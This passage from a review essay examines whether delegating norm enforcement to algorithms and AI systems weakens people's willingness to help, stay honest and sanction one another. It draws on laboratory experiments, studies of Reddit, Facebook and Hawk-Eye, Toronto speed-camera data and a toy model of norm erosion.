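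Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that people managed by an algorithm come to see others more as tools than as people. In the slogan experiment, people who had dealt with a human manager may instead have written more and better advice because they had learned more that was worth passing on, without being any kinder. But that can't explain why, in a survey of transport, distribution and logistics workers, those managed by algorithms were also less inclined to help or support their colleagues. This held after the researchers controlled for firm size, job satisfaction, gender and income. The survey can't rule out every other difference between workplaces, so neither piece of evidence is decisive alone.

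The type of management task matters. In another of the studies, participants read about a workplace where a human manager either evaluated workers' performance or planned their schedules, alone or with an algorithm's help. The algorithm reduced people's motivation to help others only when the task was evaluation. In Schlund and Zitek's telephone sales study, people similarly minded an algorithm more than a person when it evaluated staff but not when it helped them improve. Evaluation is the management task closest to enforcement, so the result is discouraging for AI enforcement in particular.

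The result also suggests that human oversight may not help much, because a human manager was involved in both versions. Another study tested human involvement directly and found that the effect persisted. Regular contact between workers seems to be a better remedy. In the survey, the link between algorithmic management and unhelpfulness was weaker among workers who often interacted socially. However, workplaces that make time for this may be friendlier in other ways, which could explain the difference.

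All these comparisons are with a human manager, so they can't show whether an algorithm makes people less helpful or a human manager makes them more helpful. No independent replication seems to have appeared. The 20% figure also comes from online workers advising strangers, and people may be slower to stop helping a colleague they see every day.

### Working next in line to a machine

People may also make less effort for others because fewer of those around them are human. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, set up a small assembly line at an American university. Three workers took turns colouring in a grid. Each had 12 seconds to copy one colour of a pattern before the grid moved on to the next worker. In half of the conditions, a program set to perform as well as the average human took one of the three places. Some participants earned money for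 their own output, while others received a third of the team's earnings.

The 192 human participants produced less, on average, when they shared the line with a program (p = 0.012). *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023), the later published version, reports that the drop in output was greatest under team pay.

Team pay gives people two reasons to work harder for human teammates than for programs. First, each cent a worker produces adds a third of a cent to every member's share, but a program's share benefits nobody, so a generous worker has less reason to make an effort when a teammate is a program. Second, a worker knows that a human next in line will see a half-finished grid and lose money because of it. Corgnet and colleagues conclude that both reasons matter. Under individual pay, where a worker's output doesn't affect anyone else's earnings,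 they attribute the lower effort alongside programs to a lack of envy, since people don't mind falling behind a program.

The program in this experiment neither monitored nor penalised anyone, so the results concern the loss of human colleagues. A firm that installed monitoring software but kept its teams together might not see the same effect. The results also show that people can influence each other's effort just by being present, without complaining or imposing a penalty.

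### Lying to a person and lying to a machine

Honesty is easier to compare across settings than helpfulness, because researchers can work out how often people would report a lucky result if they all told the truth. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and paid them 2 Swiss francs for each successful toss they reported. Nobody could check the tosses, so students could lie without risking a penalty. Some reported to a person, by voice call or text chat. Others filled in an online form or spoke to an automated phone system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

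An honest group should report success about half the time. If people never lie to their own disadvantage, and $p$ is the share of tosses a group reports as successful, then the share of unsuccessful tosses it misreports is

$$m = 2p - 1.$$

A group that reports 60% success, for example, has lied about a fifth of its unsuccessful tosses.

| How students reported | Tosses reported as successful | Unsuccessful tosses misreported |
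|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 54% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 56% | 11.8% |
| Automated phone system | 60% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 62% | 23.4% |

Students lied about three times as often on the form as in a call with a person. Their honesty depended on whether a person received the report. The difference between speaking and typing to a person was small and not statistically significant, and hearing a recorded human voice did not make students much more honest than the form did.

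Students who reported to a machine also told bigger lies. By chance, 5.5% of students should have had eight or more successes. Among those who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed this many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. Students apparently avoided claims that would make them look like liars to another person, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's account of reputation.

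The students' own motivation may also not have changed at all. Someone who is honest partly because they have an audience will lie more when the audience goes and less when it comes back. On this reading, reporting to a machine reveals how much of people's honesty depended on an audience, without crowding out honesty in any lasting way.

In a second experiment, new students did one round of coin tosses under identical conditions and then chose between a call and the form for another round. They split almost evenly, but the chance of choosing the form rose by about 4 percentage points for each extra success a student had reported in the first round. Dishonest people's preference for the form is probably stronger than this, because many high scores were just luck. An organisation that offers both channels should therefore expect more false reports through the automated one, even if automation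 makes nobody less honest.

The machines in these experiments, from 2013 and 2014, were primitive, and later studies of more lifelike ones had mixed results. According to the literature review in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), Biener and Waeber found that people were more honest with a human than with a chatbot. But two other teams found that people cheated less with a robot or an on-screen character present than when alone, as long as it seemed aware of what they were doing. An AI system that people feel is watching them may therefore restore some of the honesty lost with an online form.

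### Lying when a machine can catch it

A real enforcer can catch and penalise a lie, which might cancel out the temptation to lie to a machine. Protte and Mir Djawadi tested this with 170 students in Paderborn, Germany. Each student privately drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and reported it on a computer. One student per session won a prize of €15 times the number they reported. The researchers had secretly put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so almost any report above 2 was a lie.

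Before paying the winner, either the experimenter or a computer program checked the report, using the same rules. The chance of a check rose with the number reported, from 10% for a 1 to 60% for a 6. If the check found a lie, the chance of a penalty depended on how big the lie was. For a student who drew $a$ and reported a higher number $r$, the overall chance of a penalty was

$$\frac{r}{10} \times \frac{r-a}{r} = \frac{r-a}{10}.$$

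A winner who had drawn a 2 and reported a 3 therefore had a 10% chance of a penalty, and one who reported a 6 had a 40% chance. The penalty cut the prize to €15, half the €30 that an honest report of 2 would have earned. Reporting a 6 still paid the most on average, at €60.

Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the report and whether to reduce the prize.

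| Checker and rules | Honest | Exaggerated, but not to 6 | Claimed a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules known | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules known | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, rules hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, whether a human or a machine did the checking made almost no difference. When the rules were hidden, nearly half of those facing the machine claimed the maximum, more than twice the share among those facing a human. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the machine's hidden rules seem mainly to have led students who would have lied anyway to tell bigger lies.

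Protte and Mir Djawadi compared the size of lies only among students who lied, 22 facing the machine with hidden rules and 17 facing the human. This comparison could mislead, because the type of checker may affect who decides to lie. Comparing everyone in the two groups avoids this problem. Eighteen of the 38 students facing the machine claimed a 6, compared with 9 of the 43 facing the human, a difference that is also unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the result depends on a few dozen students making one decision each.

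The lack of any difference under known rules seems to conflict with the coin-tossing results. The results probably differ because all the students in Paderborn typed their reports into a computer, whoever was going to check them, and only the winner would face the checker, so no student had to lie directly to a person.

It is harder to explain why hidden rules encouraged such big lies to the machine. Students in every group thought that humans made more mistakes and used more discretion than machines, so students hoping to escape detection should have lied more to the human. Perhaps they worried that a person would find a 6 suspicious and investigate, but expected a machine to treat all lies alike. If every lie carried the same unknown risk, they had no reason to choose a less profitable one.

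In this experiment, students facing the machine exaggerated more when its rules were hidden, reporting an average of 4.2, compared with 3.2 when the rules were known. Operators of automated systems often hide their rules to stop people from gaming them. But the known rules in this experiment showed students that the risk rose with every step of exaggeration. Publishing rules that reveal a safe way to cheat could easily have the opposite effect.

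### Choosing a punisher

When rule-breakers can choose who punishes them, they seem to prefer a machine in some situations, much as the likely cheaters in Zurich preferred the online form. In a public goods experiment, players were required to contribute all 200 of their points. Those who contributed less lost points, and they could choose whether a computer or a human observer imposed the penalty. In one version, both had to follow the same fixed table of penalties. In another, the observer could choose between a mild and a severe table, while the computer picked one at random. In a third, players did not know what the penalties would be.

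Players who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a human to be angrier about a serious breach, or found it less embarrassing to face a computer. The experimenters also let some human punishers hand the decision to the computer. Most were reluctant, but they were more willing when they had no say over the size of the penalty.

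Players generally found penalties about equally fair whether a human or the computer imposed them. But in the version with two tables, they found the mild penalty fairer when a human had chosen it than when the computer had picked it at random. The player lost the same number of points in both cases, but only the human had shown mercy. Similarly, Burdin and colleagues found that agents were more generous to a principal who had chosen not to control them. If mercy helps people accept a rule, an automated punisher loses that benefit even when its penalties are no harsher.

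Because players chose their punisher after they had contributed, the experiment can't show whether people contribute more or less under an automated punisher.

### Cooperating in a group with a machine

Most people will work and talk in groups that include both humans and AIs, and the norm of contributing might weaken if people feel they owe nothing to a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no sign of this in a public goods game with 236 participants. Each group had three people and one bot. Some groups believed the bot was a fourth person, and others knew it was an AI. Members received 100 tokens in each of ten rounds, and after each round they learned the group's total contribution but not how much each member had given.

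Participants gave almost the same amount in both kinds of group. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction, though they had not set that margin before collecting the data. Participants also agreed about which contributions were acceptable, whatever they believed about the fourth player. After the group game, each participant decided once whether to cooperate with one member of their group, and the AI label made no detectable difference to that decision either.

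Mutzner and colleagues conclude that people follow the group's behaviour and largely ignore whether its members are human or AI. That may be true, but participants could hardly tell what the fourth member was doing. The researchers programmed some bots to give everything, some to match the group's average and some to give nothing, and these differences had no significant effect on what people contributed. If people barely notice a member who contributes nothing, it is not surprising that a label on that member has little effect. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that people might react quite differently to an AI whose contributions they could see.

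The share of machines in the group may also matter. Mutzner and colleagues describe an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which participants believed that all their partners were machines, and cooperated less than they did with humans. Adding punishment raised cooperation, but the gap closed only when punishment and rewards were both available. These experiments suggest that a few AI members are unlikely to damage a group's norm of cooperation, at least in the short term, but that people may feel less bound by the norm when nobody else in the group is human.

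Neither experiment used an AI to enforce norms. Mutzner and colleagues found that people can follow a norm alongside a machine. But their participants could not penalise anyone, so the experiment did not test whether people would still enforce the norm on each other if a machine enforced it for them.

### Replacing the group's judgement, and taking the machine away

An experiment by three economists at Wuhan University addresses that question much more directly. In *Endogenous AI-tocracy*, Bai, Wei and Xue (2023) registered a 20-round public goods game for groups of four. In some groups, players score one another after each round based on their contributions, and everyone sees the resulting ranking. In others, an AI trained on the scores those players gave does the scoring. For each type of scoring, a low score costs a player money in one version but not in the other. A comparison group has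 no scores.

This design isolates the effect of replacing peer enforcement with software. The AI imitates human judgements, so if players contribute less under its scores than under similar scores from each other, they probably care about who is judging them. The researchers planned to have 368 participants.

A second experiment, for 160 people, lets groups vote on whether to have the AI score. One randomly drawn vote decides, and the group votes again halfway through the game. The registry entry marks the trial as completed but lists no results.

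The second vote could provide evidence about the effects of removing the AI score. If a group has the score for ten rounds and then drops it, its contributions in the last ten rounds will show how well cooperation survives. Groups that vote to drop the score may be unusual, but this problem is partly solved by the random draw that decides the outcome when members split two to two. However, 160 people make only 40 groups, and few of those are likely to have the score in the first half and then split evenly in the second vote.

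None of the experiments described here with published results tested whether people still follow a rule after researchers switch off the AI enforcing it. Abel and colleagues' follow-up slogan task came closest, but it measured volunteers' effort, and the AI had not enforced a rule. A proper test could adapt Mizuno and Shimizu's penalty-removal experiment, giving some groups a human enforcer and others an AI.

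*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and repeatedly had to coordinate with each other. Some had automatic help with braking or steering, which the researchers later switched off. Drivers with steering assistance did not develop the habit of taking turns to give way, even after the assistance ended.

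The steering software handled a problem that the drivers would otherwise have had to solve between themselves, so they never learned to solve it. It had this effect without threatening them or signalling distrust. An AI enforcer could do the same to a newly formed group, whose members might never need to work out what they expect of each other. A group that had settled its norms before it began using the software would have more to rely on, and Shirado and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence about whether such a group would forget them.

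## Observations of automated enforcement in use

The drivers in Shirado and colleagues' experiment had steering assistance before they had formed any habits with each other. Reddit's communities, by contrast, already had rules and volunteers enforcing them by hand when Automod, the word-matching program, arrived in 2012. If software makes such volunteers feel unneeded, they should do less once it takes over part of their work.

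### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (He, Hong and Raghu, 2025) studied 156 communities that adopted Automod and found that their volunteer moderators did more work afterwards. Policing, such as telling a member that a post had broken a rule, rose by 20.9%, particularly for rules that call for judgement. In larger communities, moderators also offered members more explanations and suggestions. Moderators became more likely to stay on.

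The communities adopted Automod at different times during 2013 and 2014, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that did not yet. For example, if policing rose by 30% in communities that had just adopted Automod and by 10% over the same months in those still without it, the researchers would attribute the difference, about 20%, to the program.

This method can mislead if communities adopt Automod just when their moderators are about to get busier anyway, perhaps because of a planned clean-up. The researchers checked for this in an earlier version of the study. They found no unusual trend in moderators' activity in the six months before adoption, and 15 moderators said in interviews that adoption was not part of a wider plan. The researchers also adjusted for the numbers of user comments and active moderators. Coincidental timing therefore seems unlikely to explain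 the whole rise.

A more awkward problem is that the data covered only what moderators wrote in public. A moderator who removed posts silently before Automod arrived and left a note each time afterward would seem to be working harder.

The earlier version, *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, reports similar overall increases of 20.2% in corrective activity and 14.9% in supportive activity. The increases came mainly in large communities with detailed rules. In smaller communities with shorter lists of rules, the estimates imply that policing fell by about 20%, and explanations and suggestions by about 25%. Moderators there also chatted less with members. It looks as if the program replaced volunteers where it left them little to do, and freed them for harder work where plenty remained. On average, the increase in policing lasted, but explanations and suggestions rose most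 in the first few months and then fell back.

The moderators may have cared more about their rules, or they may just have had more to do. He and colleagues attribute most of the extra explaining to the extra policing, since members whose posts are removed under a vague rule need to be told why. Automod can also flag doubtful posts for review, so moderators see cases they would otherwise have missed. Both effects could occur without any change in motivation. The improvement in retention is better evidence that moderators cared more, because unpaid moderators can leave at any time, but the job may only have become less tiring.

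These bots followed fixed rules, and the result may depend on that. In an interview with Becker (2022), in *Man or Machine?*, Qinglai He recalled moderating a Reddit community for data visualisation whose first rule was that every chart must be of high quality. The moderators mostly left that rule to people, because nobody could define "high quality" in a way a bot could check. Qinglai He and colleagues found that moderators moved towards this kind of work. A language model like the one in Reddit's Rules Hub can now do some of it. If a community hands over its subjective rules as well, its moderators may have little other work to move to, like those in the small communities.

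Moderators also differ from ordinary members. They volunteered for the work, and they have a title, the power to remove posts and some standing to maintain. The question about peer enforcement is mostly whether ordinary members still object when they see an advert in the wrong place, which He and colleagues did not measure.

Members still report breaches after more than a decade of automated moderation. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators who together oversee more than 400 communities. Their review queues contain both reports from members and posts flagged by Automod, and some moderators deal with the members' reports first. But the survey has no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show whether reporting has declined. Pressing a report button also takes less courage than rebuking someone in public.

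### Less central members

In *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities*, Safadi, Lalor and Berente (2021) studied how the pattern of who replied to whom on Reddit changed as bots became more active. They distinguished "supervisory" bots, which enforce rules, from "reflexive" ones, which post content, such as a summary whenever someone links to Wikipedia. With more supervisory bots, conversation became less centralised, meaning that it revolved less around a few prominent people.

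The published version covers nearly 70 million posts. In *Bots increase online user engagement but stifle meaningful discussion, study shows*, Roddel (2025) reports the researchers' explanation that key members used to coordinate with each other and the wider community to establish and enforce norms. In their account, automated moderation makes this less necessary, so those members lose their central place.

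That would be an important finding, but the data directly show only a change in the pattern of replies. A respected member may get fewer replies because she no longer needs to settle arguments about the rules, or because thousands of newcomers have joined and talk among themselves. Growth is a particular concern because a growing forum also needs more bots, so growth could explain both changes. A forum that depends less on a few dominant people is also not necessarily worse at keeping its norms.

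The study is easier to reconcile with He and colleagues' than it first seems. A moderator can remove more posts and still play a smaller part in the conversation, especially if she has stopped chatting with members. Members might then hardly know even diligent moderators, and the moderators' workload would be a poor measure of how strong the community's norms are.

### Umpires under review

Moderators sometimes make decisions knowing that a machine may prove them wrong. Tennis umpires have worked under this pressure since professional tennis introduced review by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks where the ball lands. Almog, who also worked on the caption-writing experiment, studied the umpires' decisions with colleagues in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024).

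Umpires called 42.8% of close balls in when there was no review and 49.0% when there was. They therefore made fewer mistakes on balls that had landed in and more on balls that had landed out. These figures compare tournaments with and without review, so other differences in the umpires or the play could also have affected the calls.

The umpires probably shifted because a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so having it reversed in front of a crowd is embarrassing. If so, they moved towards the less embarrassing mistake. This is evidence about professional judgement and has little to do with norms, because umpires are paid to make accurate calls and there is no reason to think that review made them care less about accuracy. But a moderator under automated review might similarly leave a doubtful post up because wrongly deleting it would look worse.

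### After a machine deletes a comment

The largest study of people subject to automated enforcement comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million comments by adults in the United States to examine what people do after software deletes something they wrote.

Facebook's software gives each comment a score for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, so that readers see it only if they change their settings. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the person who wrote it. A comment just below the higher threshold is almost identical to one just above, so the threshold works rather like a coin toss. It isn't a perfect one, because users' reports can get a comment below the threshold deleted, and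 other systems can spare one above it. The researchers allowed for this by dividing one jump by another:

$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{change in later breaches at the threshold}}{\text{change in the chance of deletion at the threshold}}$$

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later breaches by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer later breaches per person.

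In the week after Facebook deleted a comment from people with no recent breaches, it hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments than the average of 0.23 for people just below the deletion threshold. They also wrote 4.6 fewer comments than the average of 13. A rough calculation puts their rate at 1.3 breaches per 100 comments instead of 1.8, so commenting less accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Over four weeks, the effect on how much they wrote became indistinguishable from zero, but the reduction in breaches persisted. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, improved by a similar amount.

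On average, people did not break the rule more often after an automated deletion, so there is no sign here of the backlash that control aversion might cause. This does not show that they had come to agree with the rule. The software was still running, and they had just learned that it would act, so fear of a further penalty is enough to explain the result. The software also counted the violations, so someone who learned to word threats to avoid detection would appear to have stopped breaking the rule.

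Deletion improved other people's behaviour too. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment led to about 0.9 fewer later breaches, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the deletion threshold. The reduction barely changed when the researchers left out later comments by the person whose comment Facebook had deleted. There was no significant effect in longer threads.

The other participants probably behaved better because nobody had provoked them. They are less likely to have learned the norm, because Facebook gives them no indication that a comment was removed. The lack of provocation is a benefit, and may make it easier for people to stay civil. But it also meant that the participants had no occasion to tell the offender to stop, and saw nobody else do so.

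Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour. Hidden comments had lower scores than deleted ones, so the comparison is not exact, and deletion might have shown an even larger effect if the researchers could have compared it with no action. But the difference makes sense if people change their behaviour because they learn they have broken a rule, since deletion comes with a warning and hiding is designed to be less conspicuous.

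### Drivers after the cameras leave

Facebook never turned its software off, so the study cannot show what people would do without it. Speed cameras allow a better test, because cities move them and sometimes have to remove them altogether.

Toronto began rotating 50 speed cameras through zones near schools in 2020, keeping each in place for several months. Officers reviewed the images before the city charged anyone. *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023), from the research institute of SickKids, the city's children's hospital, includes speeds at 39 sites before a camera arrived, while it was there, and four to six weeks after it left. The table sums the shares of vehicles across the speeding bands.

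| Speed limit | Measure | Before | With camera | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (8 sites) | Any speeding | 64.2% | 42.6% | 52.5% |
| | More than 10 km/h over | 16.4% | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| 40 km/h (26 sites) | Any speeding | 48.1% | 29.2% | 42.6% |
| | More than 10 km/h over | 11.9% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| 50 km/h (5 sites) | Any speeding | 52.2% | 27.6% | 47.9% |
| | More than 10 km/h over | 13.8% | 4.7% | 11.1% |

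After the cameras were removed, speeding stayed below its original level in every row. If the cameras had crowded out drivers' own motivation, it should have ended up above that level, as lateness did at the day-care centres in Haifa. On the 40 km/h roads, where most of the sites were, about 70% of the improvement in ordinary speeding had disappeared within six weeks, but only about 40% of the improvement in serious speeding had.

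The cameras recorded the figures in the middle column over several months, but the before and after figures come from only two or three weekdays at each site, and there is no comparison group for the weeks after removal. Some of the earlier measurements date from before the pandemic. If traffic was slowing across Toronto for other reasons, the cameras will seem to have had a more lasting effect than they did. According to SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*, which summarises the later journal article on the programme, speeding returned fully to its earlier level. Whether the return was partial or complete, it looks like drivers went back to their old habits. Linda Rothman, the journal article's senior author, concludes in Parachute's *Q&A with Dr. Linda Rothman on Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) in Toronto* (2025) that cities need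 to keep cameras in place or rotate them, and to redesign roads as well.

Those drivers still lived in a city with cameras, and a camera might have returned to the same street at any time. That changed in November 2025, when the province of Ontario banned municipal speed cameras. The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compares speeds at 104 sites while the cameras were operating and after the ban. The share of vehicles travelling at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0% to 8.1%. Helmer (2026) reports in *Ottawa speed cameras are gone, and now speeders are back* that compliance with the speed limit at former camera sites in Ottawa fell from 87% to 41% within three months.

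Neither comparison includes the years before the cameras, so these apparent collapses don't show that cameras ruined drivers' self-discipline. Other data partly fill that gap for Toronto. At the 191 sites with suitable records in the hospital's evaluation, the share of vehicles more than 10 km/h over the limit before any camera arrived was 22% on 30 km/h roads, 15% on 40 km/h roads and 27% on 50 km/h roads. After the ban, the shares were about 19%, 6% and 8%. The two sets of sites differ, and Toronto has made other changes to its roads since, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the cameras. Still, there is no sign that more than five years of automated enforcement left drivers more likely to speed than they were before it.

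There is a little evidence about roads the cameras never covered. *Using Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data*, a study of speed cameras at roadworks, cites research from Illinois in which speeding fell by between 0% and 44% a mile and a half past the camera. At worst, then, speeding returned to its earlier level, and drivers did not speed up to make up for lost time. A mile and a half is not far, though, and many drivers may have wondered whether there was another camera. Toronto's officials suspect the ban has raised speeds across the whole city, but they say they lack the data to check.

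Speeding is in some ways an easy test for automated enforcement to pass, because cameras can't weaken a motivation that drivers never had. About half of Toronto's drivers were over the limit before the cameras were installed, which suggests that many of them did not regard the exact limit as a norm. Serious speeding is more informative, because more than four in five drivers at the 39 sites were already keeping within 10 km/h of the limit before the cameras, whether out of consideration for children, fear of a crash or fear of the police. About a month after the cameras were removed, the share doing so was slightly higher than before they were installed.

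## Arguments that delegated enforcement weakens human institutions

Most norms depend on people who speak up when others break them, as well as on each person's own compliance. For example, a forum member might tell a newcomer that adverts don't belong there. A group could lose the people who speak up even if everyone stayed just as motivated to follow the norms themselves, because someone can follow a rule for years without ever correcting those who break it.

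Several writers have worried about what happens when technology takes over this work. Their concerns combine into an argument with five steps:

1. People teach norms and keep them alive partly by sanctioning each other, which can mean anything from a raised eyebrow to expulsion.
2. When an AI system catches and penalises breaches, members have less need to do so.
3. Members then get less practice at it, and fewer of them remain willing.
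4. Newcomers learn what the system penalises but not why the rule exists.
5. The group can no longer uphold the norm by itself, so it depends on the system and on whoever sets the system's rules.

### A toy case

In a made-up example, 60% of a club's members are willing to object when someone breaks a rule, and the norm can survive without outside help as long as at least 40% are willing. The club installs an AI system that deals with every breach. Each year a tenth of the members leave, including a tenth of the willing ones, and their replacements never learn to object because they never see anyone do it. The willing share falls to 54% after one year, then to 48.6%, 43.7% and 39.4%. The norm therefore survives if the club withdraws the AI after three years but fails if it waits for four. Behaviour looks equally good in both years while the system is running, so nobody has any warning that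 the norm would fail without it.

The answer changes if newcomers still see members enforce the rules. Let $w_t$ be the percentage of members who are willing after $t$ years, and $n$ the percentage of newcomers who become willing. Then

$$w_{t+1} = 0.9\,w_t + 0.1\,n.$$

| Newcomers who become willing | Members willing after 4 years | Members willing in the long run | Norm fails if the AI goes |
|---|---|---|---|
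| 0% | 39.4% | 0% | After 4 years or more |
| 30% | 49.7% | 30% | After 11 years or more |
| 45% | 54.8% | 45% | Never |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Never |

Suppose 60% of newcomers become willing if they see members enforce a rule, and none become willing if they don't. The norm is then permanently secure if at least two-thirds of newcomers see members enforce it. The club could make this happen by leaving some breaches for its members to handle.

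This favorable result assumes that newcomers only need to see some enforcement. If they copy how much they see, the habit weakens with each generation. For example, if members handle half of all breaches and newcomers are half as likely as current members to become willing to enforce, the willing share shrinks by 5% a year and drops below 40% after eight years. Li and colleagues found people who copy others in this way, but those who punish more when cooperation is common could slow or even reverse the decline.

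### How people uphold norms together

There is good evidence that people police each other without an authority telling them to. The psychologist Nolan describes informal sanctions such as dirty looks, gossip, criticism and ostracism, and cites many laboratory and field studies in which people used them for the common good. Nolan argues that an environmental policy can change behaviour permanently without constant monitoring only if it also influences the culture around that behaviour.

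*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms in terms of sanctioning. On its definition, a behaviour is normative when people across a community, including strangers, conventionally show approval of it or disapproval of its opposite. If software enforced a rule and members stopped reacting to breaches, the rule would still be a norm in this sense only if the software's reactions had become one of the community's conventions.

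Political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the classic account of groups that enforce their own rules. She studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. In those that lasted, the people who monitored compliance were users themselves or answered to the users. Where farmers took turns using irrigation water, for instance, a farmer waiting for his turn had a strong reason to watch the one before him. Watching took little effort, and seeing that others mostly kept the rules made him more willing to keep them too.

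Penalties in these communities usually started small and grew with repeated or serious breaches. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies Ostrom's ideas to AI, explains that such graduated sanctions deter people without letting an occasional lapse spoil all later dealings.

Ostrom's findings don't rule out AI enforcement. The communities she studied sometimes hired guards, who worked well if they answered to the people using the shared resource. A forum comes close to meeting that condition if it chooses its own filter, writes the rules and can switch the filter off, but not if a distant company imposes the filter. But even a filter that members control may hide what the waiting farmer could see, which is whether others are complying, unless it reports how many people are.

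### Whether people stop enforcing

It is much less certain that members stop enforcing a norm once someone else does it. *Authority or Autonomy?* presents a model of groups facing a shared risk, in which central punishment inhibits peer punishment at every level of risk. A model can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. On Reddit, volunteer moderators on average did more policing after a bot took over part of their work, although those in small communities seem to have done less.

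In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand had 516 American participants play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. The game had either no punishment or a central system that inspected some contributions and fined anyone who had held money back. Participants who had played with central punishment later shared more with strangers than those who had played without it (32% of their money, compared with 25%). The study also measured willingness to punish, by letting participants pay after the game to punish a stranger who had taken another person's money.

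Participants who had experienced central enforcement spent 28% of their money on punishing the thief, while the others spent about 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate survey of 707 Americans, those with more confidence in the police and courts also shared slightly more but were no more or less inclined to punish.

These results count against the idea that central enforcement quickly makes people unwilling to punish. However, players in the comparison groups couldn't punish each other either, so the central system didn't deprive anyone of practice at punishing. A proper test would start with groups that already punish free riders themselves, let a machine take over the punishing in some groups, and later remove it.

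New pairs in Shirado and colleagues' driving experiment never learned to take turns if they had steering assistance, which is better evidence that software can hinder practice. Established groups may recover more easily. Leibo and colleagues mention users who built shared block lists during GamerGate, an online harassment campaign, because they found the platforms' moderation inadequate. These users had relied on central moderation but could still organise sanctions when it failed.

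People have reasons both to stop enforcing norms and to continue. Leibo and colleagues note that everyone in a community benefits when someone corrects bad behaviour, so each member would rather leave the effort to others. An AI system makes leaving it to others easier to justify. But confronting a rule-breaker also shows commitment to the group and earns trust, so people have a reason to keep doing it even when it isn't strictly necessary. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating tasks to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

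### What newcomers learn

The strongest evidence that enforcement can weaken the teaching of norms comes from human enforcement in an African kingdom. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) studied people in the Congolese city of Kananga whose ancestors had lived inside or just outside the Kuba Kingdom. From the early 17th century, the kingdom developed courts with juries, a police force and taxation, while its neighbours lived in independent villages and small chieftaincies. Rivers formed most of the border, and some of the groups on either side had common ancestors, so differences between their descendants may be due to the state.

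Each participant sat alone in a tent and divided 3,000 francs with another party, 100 francs at a time. Before each roll of a coloured die, participants silently chose which colour would win the money for them, so nobody could catch them cheating. Honest players would have given away about 1,500 francs on average. The 499 participants gave about 1,000, and those of Kuba descent gave 112 francs less than the rest. In another game, 10% of the Kuba descendants pocketed cash at least once when they could do so unobserved, compared with 3.8% of the others.

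Lowes and colleagues explain this with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini. In the model, parents put effort into teaching honesty because they care how their children behave. If the state makes even dishonest children behave well, the teaching achieves less, so parents do less of it. In line with this, Kuba parents thought it less important to teach children obedience and respect for rules than other parents did. The two groups did not differ on unrelated qualities such as imagination.

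Lowes and colleagues studied a single kingdom that had several institutions, so they can't tell which ones mattered. Their cleanest comparison, between groups with the same ancestry, involves only 105 people. Other studies have found that good institutions and honest behaviour are correlated, and Lowes and colleagues think this may be because honest societies build better institutions. Their result also seems to conflict with the greater generosity that Stagnaro and colleagues observed after ten rounds of enforcement. But both findings could be correct if enforcement gets adults into the habit of cooperating while giving them less reason to teach their children to cooperate.

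Wikipedia provides an example closer to AI. *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013), a blog post, summarises research by Halfaker and colleagues on Wikipedia's new editors. The share of newcomers who made worthwhile contributions had not changed since 2006, but more of them had an edit reversed in their first session. Halfaker and colleagues largely blame the bots and semi-automated tools that editors built to reject bad edits with as little effort as possible. A newcomer whose edit is reversed may leave before finding out what was wrong with it.

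People operate many of these tools, so the problem may be that the tools make rejection easy, more than that they are automated. Automation doesn't have to end explanations, since moderators in large Reddit communities gave more of them after their communities adopted the bot.

Newcomers have even less to learn from a rule that nobody can break. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for making wrongdoing impossible by design instead of forbidding it. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit gives its driver no reason to wonder whether speeding is wrong. Brownsword worries that as such designs accumulate, people will have too few chances to do the right thing because they believe it is right. One such design does little harm, but a community that met them everywhere might struggle to think morally.

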